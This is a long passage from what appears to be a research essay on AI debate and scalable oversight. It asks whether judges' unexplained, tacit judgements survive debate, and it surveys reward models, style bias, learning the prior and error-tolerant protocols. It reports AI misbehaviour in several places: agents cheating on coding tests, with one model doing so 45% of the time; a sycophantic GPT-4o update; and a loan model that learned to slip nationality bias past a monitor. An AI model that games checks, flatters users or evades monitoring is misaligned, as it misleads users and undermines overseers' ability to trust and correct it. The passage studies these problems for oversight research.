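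It is also unclear whether the special style helped both sides. When neither side's speeches were altered, the first side won 70.8% of the time, slightly more than when its own speeches had the special style. The whole shift seems to come from altering the second side's speeches. But only 72 people read the unaltered debates, so the 70.8% figure could be several points too high or too low.

Liu and colleagues also selected which altered debates to use. They showed each one to six AI models, kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of alterations that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical change of style might have a smaller effect. But training also selects arguments that have worked on a judge, and repeats the selection many more times. Liu and colleagues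 told their debaters which styles to use, whereas the critic in Google DeepMind's experiment started using bold type and writing of catastrophic flaws during training.

The judges were right only about half the time, with or without the alterations, so they seem to have had little to go on apart from style. In the researchers' statistical model, an alteration multiplied the odds of choosing the altered side by about 1.4. If it favoured the wrong side, a judge who would otherwise have been right 50% of the time would be right 41% of the time, but one who would otherwise have been right 90% of the time would be right 86% of the time. If style has the same strength in every debate, it reduces accuracy most where the arguments do least to settle the question, which would include the debate about the letter.

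Speaking order appeared to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and the honest side went first in the two stories that people solved most often, so either an advantage from going first or easier stories could explain the gap.

### Whether judges noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked people whether either side had seemed biased in its style, presentation or reasoning. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30% picked the altered side, and 11% could also name the type of alteration. People who had said they were familiar with the type used in their debate followed it just as often as others.

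Judges who identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it. But they answered after giving their verdicts, and people who have just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. They were no more accurate about the culprit, because the altered side was right as often as it was wrong.

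Many participants also explained their verdicts, and Liu and colleagues sorted 242 of these explanations by the main reason given. People who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But most of those who relied on it had read one of the two easier stories, so the gap may not be a good reason to advise judges to focus on physical evidence. In the story of a stolen necklace, where the main physical clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. In the story of a missing football player, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Whether physical evidence helps seems to depend on whether the story contains a good physical clue.

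Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from style either. In altered debates, 69% of those who cited it sided with the altered speaker, about the same share as among those who cited a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime. Only 13 of 194 explanations of verdicts on altered debates referred to any bias, and some of those referred to a bias other than the one being tested. One participant who chose the wrong culprit did name what influenced them, saying they were going with their gut because they were reserved themselves and identified with a reserved suspect.

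Style was therefore a tacit cue for at least some of these judges. A debater who answered only their stated reasons, which were about carpets and pockets, would not have addressed the influence of style. The experiment can't show which judges the style influenced, because nobody judged the same debate twice.

Confidence did not predict accuracy in these debates. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, whereas the most confident human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right about 75% of the time after a debate. This may be because a fact such as Concorde's first passenger flight makes people more confident and more accurate, while a well-told but mistaken account of a crime only makes them more confident.

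### Why experimenters remove tells

A tell is a sign, separate from the argument, of which debater is dishonest. Experimenters usually try to remove tells. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the dishonest side often took longer to write its opening statement, so the judge saw neither statement until both were ready. Participants also couldn't see each other's identities until they had finished, and after reviewing earlier sessions the team advised judges and debaters to hide their frustration. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same word limit, had them write at the same time, and showed each debate in both orders.

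These precautions make sense if the aim is to learn whether argument helps. If a judge catches a liar by the delay before an answer, the arguments did not help, and the same judge might fail with an AI system, which can lie without delay.

The New York experiment shows that a tell could disappear if the adviser were a better liar. When GPT-4 acted as a single adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Its training to be honest and helpful had left it bad at lying, and judges found that it often gave itself away if they asked it to summarise the story or discuss the other answer. Human advisers could lie well, and 40% of the dishonest ones fooled the judge. Learning to spot GPT-4's lies would have helped a judge little in spotting theirs.

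But removing tells also removes cues that a judge could use well without being able to explain them. An experienced judge might sense that a debater is evading a question long before finding the evasion. If experimenters remove timing and discourage displays of feeling, they cannot find out whether that sense is reliable. Written debates still convey some tone. One student debater in New York began a reply with "Judge are u serious?" The researchers didn't measure whether such remarks helped judges or misled them.

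Liu and colleagues could not have found a helpful cue with their design, because they gave each style to the honest and the dishonest side equally often, which made its likelihood ratio 1. That is the right way to test whether useless cues influence people, but the judge of the letter may be using a cue that is ten times more common in forgeries than in genuine letters. The experiment shows that debate doesn't stop people from using bad tacit cues, but it doesn't test whether debate lets them use good ones.

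Michael and colleagues had recognised part of this gap in 2023. They noted that people learn some things from many examples, such as expert intuition and knowledge of a language, and may be unable to justify them briefly. They suggested testing debate on questions that depend on this kind of knowledge. Carro and colleagues instead tested factual claims, and Liu and colleagues used detective stories whose clues anyone could describe.

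### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with people who can make accurate judgements they can't fully explain. Researchers could collect letters by several authors, add imitations, and remove any factual mistakes that would expose an imitation. The judges would be people who had corresponded with an author for years, or experienced readers who can recognise AI-written text. Working alone, they would have to sort the letters clearly better than chance. If other people could sort them just as well using the judges' notes, the skill would not be tacit and the researchers would need a different task.

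The researchers would next choose at random which letters the same judges decide after a debate and which they decide without one. If the judges were less accurate after a debate, debate would be interfering with their skill. A second group of judges who did not know the author would read the same debates. If they became as accurate as the first group, the debaters must have put the useful cues into words. If they stayed near chance while the first group remained accurate, the first group would have kept their skill through the debate, but the debaters' arguments would not have conveyed it.

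The design should also separate debates about the letter as a whole from debates that narrow to a single phrase. If the argument against debate is right, narrowing should do the most harm. A test using only one format could miss the problem or exaggerate it.

To study priors, the researchers could tell some judges, chosen at random, that there was a rumour of forgery. They would do this equally often for genuine and forged letters, so that the rumour carried no information. Any change in the verdicts would then be due to the rumour alone, and the researchers could see whether debate reduced this effect. They could also replace some letters with paraphrases that kept the facts but not the author's style. Judges who relied on style should lose their advantage on these.

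A separate experiment should test whether judges learn anything useful from the debaters' manner. Researchers could take finished debates with known answers and rewrite every speech in the same flat tone without changing its claims. If judges did better with the originals, the debaters' manner had helped them. Researchers could also show judges each debater's reply times in some debates and withhold them in others. Both comparisons would have to include AI debaters trained to win, since developers would need to oversee those debaters and they may have lost the unintended signs of dishonesty that people show.

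Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 300 independent verdicts with debate and 300 without. One person could judge many letters, but if they misread the author in the same way each time, a hundred of their verdicts would provide much less evidence than a hundred from different people. Few authors have that many close correspondents, so the researchers would need many authors, each with a few judges. If the judges gave private verdicts before and after giving their reasons, the same letters could also test the two predictions about judges who have to justify themselves.

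## Methods that use judgements without asking for reasons

If a judge can recognise forged letters but can't say how, developers can still use the judge's verdicts without asking for reasons. They can train a model to predict the verdicts, search data for the cues behind them, or write down the background beliefs people bring to a case. They can also design debates that still work when some verdicts are wrong.

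### Learning the verdicts

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued for training reward models on people's judgements, partly because users often understand only implicitly what they want a system to do.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that an AI could learn complex behaviour from human preferences. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and people didn't have to explain it.

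The reward model gives each clip a score, r. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two clips' scores matters. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. If clip A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

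At first the scores are nearly random, so the predictions are poor. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gave A an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13 when the person chose A and 2.13 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. The calculation uses only the clips and the person's choices, so the person doesn't have to give reasons.

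A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. People were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them absolute scores. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much less well than comparing clips. In the video games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. This supports Wei Dai's worry that people lose part of their judgement when they see only fragments.

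To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Their model therefore never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the scores.

Training a reward model on raters' verdicts allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic errors. If raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, the model will learn to give long answers higher scores, and collecting more verdicts will only make it more confident in those scores.

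A reward model can also miss part of what people want. In one test, a program supplied all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A system learning to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Developers therefore need to collect new comparisons as the system's behaviour changes.

### Length, formatting and tone

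A reward model can also learn from people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the AI models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving a score to each AI model instead of each clip.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site tried to separate style from substance. They added the difference in length to the formula:

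log odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + w × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The weight w measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Dividing by the total length makes a difference of 20 tokens, or word fragments, count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but much more between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. The scores r estimate how the AI models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

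Length had the largest weight, 0.249, which was about eight times the next largest, the weight of lists. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These figures don't prove that length itself won votes. A longer answer may be better, for example because it includes the reasoning that leads to a correct result. In that case, correcting for length removes some of the substance along with the style. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials.

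In 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the AI to make fun of them. After the correction, Grok-3 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose.

Some influences on people's votes have nothing to do with the text of the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two more, found in May 2026 in votes that interrupted users' ordinary conversations with an AI model. These users favoured the answer on the left, much as the shoppers had favoured the stockings on the right, and they favoured AI models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to correct for each. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects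 for how long an answer takes to load.

The voters didn't have to know about these influences or explain them. But an analyst can correct only for cues that someone has thought to measure, and must also decide which cues voters should ignore. It makes sense to remove the effect of appearing on the left, but not the effect of style when the question is who wrote a letter.

Without such corrections, training can pick up a bias from very little data. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, human raters and GPT-4 strongly favour lists, links, bold type and emojis, and a significant bias can arise even when less than 1% of the training examples are biased. Replacing people with AI judges does not alone solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures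 of safety, world knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

### Recovering the cues from texts

Statistics can also uncover cues that readers have missed. The best-known example concerns *The Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. The two men wrote very similar prose, and both averaged between 34 and 35 words per sentence.

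The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace (1964) counted common words in essays whose authors were known. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per five thousand. Few readers would notice this difference, and the word has nothing to do with an essay's subject.

In a disputed essay of 2,000 words, we would expect Hamilton to use "upon" about six times and Madison 0.4 times. If occurrences were scattered at random, the chance of finding none would be about 0.25% for Hamilton and 67% for Madison, so an essay without the word would give a likelihood ratio of about 270 in Madison's favour. Real writers tend to repeat a word they have just used, so Mosteller and Wallace used a more cautious model. They also combined "upon" with many other words, and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve essays.

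The method would be less effective on the disputed letter. If the letter has 300 words, Hamilton's rate would give only 0.9 uses of "upon", and the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Mosteller and Wallace also had two candidates and plenty of writing by each, whereas nobody knows who might have forged the letter. Hamilton and Madison weren't trying to imitate each other's use of "upon", but a forger who knew about the test could copy the author's rate.

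### Recovering the cues from verdicts

Mosteller and Wallace found what distinguished two authors. To find the cues that influence a judge, researchers have to analyse the judge's verdicts instead.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Arduin Findeis and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for such cues. The model reads pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person chose, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more concise answer". The researchers group similar principles and test how well each predicts people's choices. They keep the best ones as a short list, then check whether a model that follows the list makes the same choices as the people did.

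This resembles the test in which a stranger sorts letters using the judge's notes, except that the judge doesn't write the notes. Its weakness is similar to that of the analysis of Arena votes. If concise answers also tend to be more confident, "prefer concise answers" and "prefer confident answers" may predict the choices equally well. To find out which one matters, researchers would have to vary length and confidence separately.

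*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding features that predict people's preferences without researchers having to propose them first. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, finds recurring differences between pairs of answers, and a language model describes them in words. Across seven sets of human preferences, a small number of these features accounted for most of what an ordinary model that people can't interpret could predict. The rest could include cues that no one has yet described. The features also revealed preferences that developers might not want to teach a model. For example, Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

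### Written scoring rules

Once developers have described the cues that ought to count, they can put them in a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding points. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for scoring AI models' answers in 5,000 conversations about health. The person or AI model applying a rubric doesn't have to explain what makes an answer good, but the rubric's writers do, so they leave out any cue they can't describe.

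A rubric can separate qualities that people combine in a single judgement. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having each quality scored separately made AI judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve the verdicts of people recruited online. This may be because these people didn't know which statements were false, a problem that a separate accuracy score would not fix.

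Scoring rules can also leave out things that any observer would notice, such as that a model that makes no mistakes has done better than one that makes mistakes and fixes them. Arena used to score how well AI models respond to correction by checking whether they fixed a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and models that were right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the rule to count every response it could judge. Two weeks later it corrected a similar fault in another score, which had measured how quickly models recovered from failed commands and so gave no credit for avoiding failures.

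### Making the prior explicit

Paul Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, concerns the assumptions an AI system uses when it moves from familiar cases to new ones. A neural network trained on past cases may handle new ones according to regularities that people would consider absurd.

Suppose most of the huskies in a set of labelled photographs are on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", a rule that will fail on a photograph of a husky indoors. People would find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Christiano wanted AI systems to learn from more data than any person could read, while using people's sense of what is plausible.

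*Notes on Learning the Prior* reconstructs how this might work:

1. An AI system proposes some background notes, z, which people can read.
2. People estimate how plausible the notes are before seeing the data.
3. They assume the notes are true and predict the answers to some of the past cases. A model learns to imitate their predictions, so that it can test the notes on all the other cases.
4. The system searches for the notes with the highest total score.
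5. People use those notes to predict a random sample of the new cases, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

The score in the fourth step is:

log(plausibility of z) + the sum, over all past cases, of log(probability given to the right answer by someone who accepts z)

Suppose notes about wolf-like dogs lead people to give the right label a probability of 90% for each of 100 photographs, and notes about snow lead them to give it 92%. The correct labels are then about nine times more likely under the snow notes. If people considered the wolf notes a thousand times more plausible before seeing the labels, the wolf notes remain more probable overall. With 1,000 photographs, the factor of nine grows to about 3.5 billion, which is enough to make the snow notes more probable.

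The notes could solve this by recording that huskies look like wolves and that the photographer usually found huskies on snow. People who read the notes would know to ignore the snow in a new collection. A network can also use both cues, but it may not learn to separate the dog's appearance from the photographer's habits.

People never have to explain their judgements. They can use intuition both to estimate how plausible the notes are and to predict each case. The judge of the letter could read notes about the author's habits and still consider whether a letter sounds wrong. But the notes can add only what someone can put into words, and the method deliberately keeps people's priors. If most people share a prejudice and the past cases don't contradict it, the system will learn it too.

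Short notes probably couldn't hold everything a large neural network learns. Christiano originally suggested that the notes could be as long as a library, and that debate or amplification could help people use the relevant parts. He later moved away from having one model summarise everything another knows, and came to think the notes would have to reflect the network's structure. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, described it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes her as later saying that the direction seemed right but that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work.

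### Why people struggle to judge a whole set of beliefs

People who can judge each statement in the notes may still be unable to judge the notes as a whole. Geoffrey Irving described this difficulty in 2021 in a write-up published the following year as *Learning the smooth prior*, with comments by the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger.

Suppose the notes describe a husky as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", then say nearly the same thing in three other ways. If each statement is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is also about 90%, because they are nearly always true or false together. Treating them as independent would give 66%. Adding an unrelated statement that is also 90% likely, such as "tomatoes are usually red", should lower the chance that all are true to about 81%. Long notes would contain many statements that overlap to different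 degrees, and people have no reliable way to work out the probability that all of them are true.

Irving observed that people normally get by reasoning about a few statements at a time. An AI system could exploit this by choosing statements that seem independent but aren't, which would make a set of beliefs look much less likely than it is. He hoped that people might need to judge only small groups of statements, and that a computer could use those judgements to calculate the probability of the whole set. He called this the n-way assumption, where n is the size of the groups, but he didn't know how to state it precisely or whether it was true.

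Shah suggested using debate. If two AI systems disagree about how probable the notes are, they can divide the notes in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. But a person would then have to judge how likely that sentence is given the rest of the notes, which may be too long to read. Shah expected that further debate could settle this, as with any other question about a large source. Irving replied that he didn't know what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it.

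Some inconsistencies appear only when someone compares separate debates. In an example Irving took from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it isn't. An AI system might recommend each policy in a separate debate without contradicting itself in either. Hubinger proposed letting a debater show what its opponent would have said about another question. This would expose the contradiction if the explanation were short enough for a person to follow.

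### Letting a debater overrule the judge

People's priors and verdicts will sometimes be wrong whatever developers do. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people have to judge. To make this assumption more realistic, the sketch covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements.

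In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposed a way to weaken the assumption. His protocol assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a rule that selects up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own.

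If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her statement that holds despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Irving was less sure what would happen with realistic limits on computing power, because Bob might then be unable to find or describe the questions the judge gets wrong.

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so he can't write it down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, the developers ask Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer, then reset him so that he can't adapt his rule to the debate. They also ask him about a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff might have to work out a lot before the debate begins, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

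The judge doesn't have to explain anything, and Bob doesn't have to show that the judge made a mistake. That protects against hidden biases, but it also lets Bob reject correct answers. Alice can win only if her argument doesn't depend too much on any small group of the judge's answers.

### Measuring ε

Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the important questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

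Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and time, then measure how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It shows how large ε can be while the system remains useful, but not how often people are wrong. If the system stops being useful above an ε of 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply.

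The first option would also miss errors that the experts share with the judges. A team of strangers with more time might judge the letter less accurately than one old friend of the author. Developers could test the friend on letters whose authorship they already know, but it's not obvious which letters to use.

This matters because ε is a fraction of some particular set of questions. Irving considered the natural distribution, which is the questions people ordinarily encounter, and the induced distribution, which is the questions people have to answer at the end of debates between trained AI systems. If people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, debaters trained to win might still steer most debates towards the remaining 1%, so that the judge is usually wrong. Developers can observe the induced distribution, but using it means assuming that people are rarely wrong about the questions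 debaters produce, which is harder to believe.

Dai also described a problem with using a broad set of questions. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can always tell whether a computer program will stop. In a debate about one program, Bob could reject every relevant answer, because those answers would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Unless Alice could prove her case without the oracle, she would lose even though the oracle was always right.

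The same could happen to a judge who can tell whether a letter sounds like this author. Questions about how the author's letters sound are far less than 1% of everything people judge. If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every question about how the letters sound. Alice then can't use the judge's sense of the author's style to show that a letter is genuine, however reliable it is. If ε is instead a share of the questions in debates about letters, Bob can't overrule the judge on all of them, but the developers must know how often the judge is wrong about letters that AI systems have chosen.

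A single number also leaves out why people make mistakes. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more errors when they are tired, rushed, stressed or dealing with something beyond their ability. Many of these errors are fairly random, while manipulation can push errors in a predictable direction.

### Counting errors within one task

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid choosing between distributions by counting errors only among the answers that a task uses. They call a task robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers change. For example, if a letter is attributed by a majority of 1,000 separate judgements and 700 favour one candidate, up to 199 judgements could change without changing the result.

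These methods need only one AI system. The system predicts how people would answer every question in the task, and a person checks a random sample of the predictions. If the system's conclusion is wrong, more than a fraction ε of its predictions must be wrong too. With an ε of 5%, 60 random checks would catch at least one wrong prediction about 95% of the time, whether the task had a thousand questions or a million. The proof becomes more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the system could also misrepresent which questions the task required.

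Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with panels of judges, this doesn't correct errors that people share. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related method on images of digits. The method uses many random glimpses of an image, each showing only a few parts, and accepts a digit if most glimpses favour it, so no single glimpse decides the result. A judgement about how a letter sounds may be harder to divide this way.

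### What the methods require and what they do about bias

| Method | Does anyone have to explain? | What happens to a bias that most judges share? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No | The model learns it |
| Recovering cues from data | The judge doesn't, but an analyst has to describe the cues | The analyst can remove it after finding it |
| Rubric | Its writers have to state what makes an answer good | It has less influence if the criteria leave it out, but the writers may add their own biases |
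| Learning the prior | No, but people have to judge written notes | The system keeps it unless the past cases contradict it |
| Letting Bob overrule a fraction ε of answers | No | It does no harm if it affects no more than that fraction |

Developers can combine these methods. Irving intended his protocol for errors that nobody can locate, and hoped that developers could deal with known errors in other ways. For example, if an analysis shows that people favour the answer on the left, developers can correct for that bias or swap the answers' positions, so they don't need to use up part of ε on it.

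However, a debate protocol that never learns how people reach their verdicts may need many of those verdicts. Li and colleagues proved a limit for all debate protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. If a debate breaks claims into smaller claims over d rounds, and ρ measures the claims' stability, as in prover-estimator debate, then finding a false claim may take on the order of ρ^d human judgements. No protocol of this kind can do substantially better.

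In the example of the 99 papers, if Alice falsely says that two thirds support her, Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of those papers at random, and ρ is 4. With five rounds of similar claims, ρ^d is 1,024. Checking every claim would take about 9.5 billion judgements, so the protocol needs far fewer, but ρ^d still grows fourfold with each round.

To do better, researchers would have to know something about the structure of human judgement. Chen and colleagues study an idealised case in which a judge's answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern, called a low-degree polynomial. They show that a person would then need to answer only one question to check an entire computation. Nobody has shown that people's judgements follow such a pattern, but Chen and colleagues consider their result a first step towards methods for judgements that a simple machine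 learning model could learn.

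## Which alignment tasks depend on unexplained judgements

Much of the work of aligning AI systems (making them act as people intend) depends on judgements like the one about the letter. Three questions help to identify which tasks do.

Tasks differ in whether the human verdict is the target itself or evidence of something else. A preference for one poster over another can be the target, while a verdict that a letter is forged is evidence about who wrote it.

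**Can people state the cues?** If they can do so within the limits of a debate, the debaters can argue about each one.

It matters whether feedback ever arrives, because judges need it to learn and developers need it to test the judges. It has to come before a mistake has done serious harm.

The judge can't state the cues used to assess the letter and gets feedback only if the forger confesses. The table applies the same questions to eight tasks.

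| Task | Target or evidence? | Can people state the cues? | Does feedback arrive? | Does it depend on unexplained judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Evidence: the proof is valid or not, whatever readers think | Yes: a reader can point to the faulty line | Yes, if the proof is in a form that a computer can check | Hardly |
| Running code tests | Evidence: the program works or it doesn't | Yes: each test gives an input and the right output | Yes, at once, for whatever the tests cover | Only in choosing the tests |
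| Rating tone | Mostly the target, if the aim is a tone people like | Partly: people can name length or bold type, but not everything that grates | Yes, from users | Yes, but the verdict needs no defence |
| Choosing research directions | Evidence of what the work will find | Partly: experts can give reasons but also rely on experience | Within days for a small experiment, after years for a whole field | Yes, but results can test some of it |
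| Noticing a manipulative or condescending reply | Both: condescension is largely a matter of how a reply feels, but people can miss manipulation | Often not: a reply may just feel wrong | Sometimes, through complaints or later regret | Yes |
| Deciding moral cases | Disputed | Often not: people may keep a verdict after giving up their reasons | No: nobody later reveals the answer | Yes |
| Reading transcripts for dishonesty | Evidence of what the system was trying to do | Partly: contradictions are easy to point out, but evasiveness is harder | Seldom: few transcripts have a known answer | Yes |
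| Judging whether an evaluation measures what it should | Evidence of how the system will behave elsewhere | Partly: some flaws are obvious, but experts disagree about how much a test shows | Perhaps only after the system has done harm | Yes |

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), name five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and change with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at working out what would have happened in other circumstances, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. Being unable to explain a judgement isn't listed separately. It is closest to the first bottleneck and makes it harder to deal with, because developers can't find a bias by asking people about it. The other four also affect tasks in the table. For example, people's values conflict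 on moral cases, and a reviewer can't pay close attention to all of ten thousand transcripts.

### Proofs and code

If a mathematician feels that a proof is wrong, another reader or a program can check it line by line, so nobody has to rely on the feeling for long. Someone still has to judge whether a theorem written for a computer matches what the mathematician meant, but that person can compare the two versions and point to any difference.

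Code tests leave more to judgement because they cover only what their writers thought of. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. An agent may also find a way to pass the tests without doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time by default.

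### When a reply feels wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's review. Its scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' judgement. It released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

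One of OpenAI's changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable replies. Users' ratings were a good measure of whether people enjoyed the replies, but poor evidence that the model was good for people, and OpenAI was using them for both.

A debate might not have handled the testers' unease any better. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no tester explicitly reported it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A debater could have answered that concern by showing that users liked the new tone.

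OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its review, so it now measures at least one thing the testers may have been sensing. It also said it would hold back a release because of such impressions even when the test results look good. One case can't show how much weight these impressions deserve. To judge that, OpenAI would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine.

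### Reading transcripts for dishonesty

A transcript is a record of what an AI system wrote and did. Developers want to know whether people, or other AI systems, can tell from a transcript that the system was dishonest. To measure this, they need transcripts for which they already know whether the system was dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such transcripts.

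Strategic deception is hard to identify because it depends on what a system believes and intends. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

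Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in an experiment with loan applications. One copy of a model summarised each application and another copy decided whether to grant the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. A careful reader might correctly sense that these summaries were unfair, but couldn't tell from them alone whether the model was planning to get past the monitor or had only picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

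They recommend changing the prompt in small ways and watching how the model's behaviour changes. This is also how researchers find out which cues influence a human judge. Testing this way takes far more work than reading transcripts, and until researchers have done it for many transcripts, readers can't get the feedback that would make their impressions trustworthy. People who audit AI systems will also struggle to stay alert for the rare harmful transcript if nearly everything they read is harmless, a problem AISI wants researchers to study.

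Even a reader whose judgements have been reliable would have to keep checking that they still are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). The detective is also assuming that the suspect couldn't have invented such an alibi. A superintelligent suspect could have, so the detail and consistency would no longer be evidence that the alibi was true.

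### Moral cases

People's moral verdicts are the target if developers only want an AI system to act in ways its users approve of, but they are only evidence if the right answer is what people would say in reflective equilibrium. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that values vary between people and cultures, depend on context and change over time, so there may be no fixed right answer for the verdicts to be evidence of.

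Carlsmith counts philosophy and some political debates as conceptual research, where feedback can't settle a question and people can only reach a view by thinking and arguing. He considers humanity's record in these fields fairly weak, because disagreements last so long. But he notes that philosophers often agree about whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Researchers could therefore put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether a debate helps them notice it.

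That would be a good test of whether debate helps people follow moral arguments. We would learn less from it about verdicts like the one on Julie and Mark, which most people kept even when their arguments were rebutted.

### Scoring research taste by results

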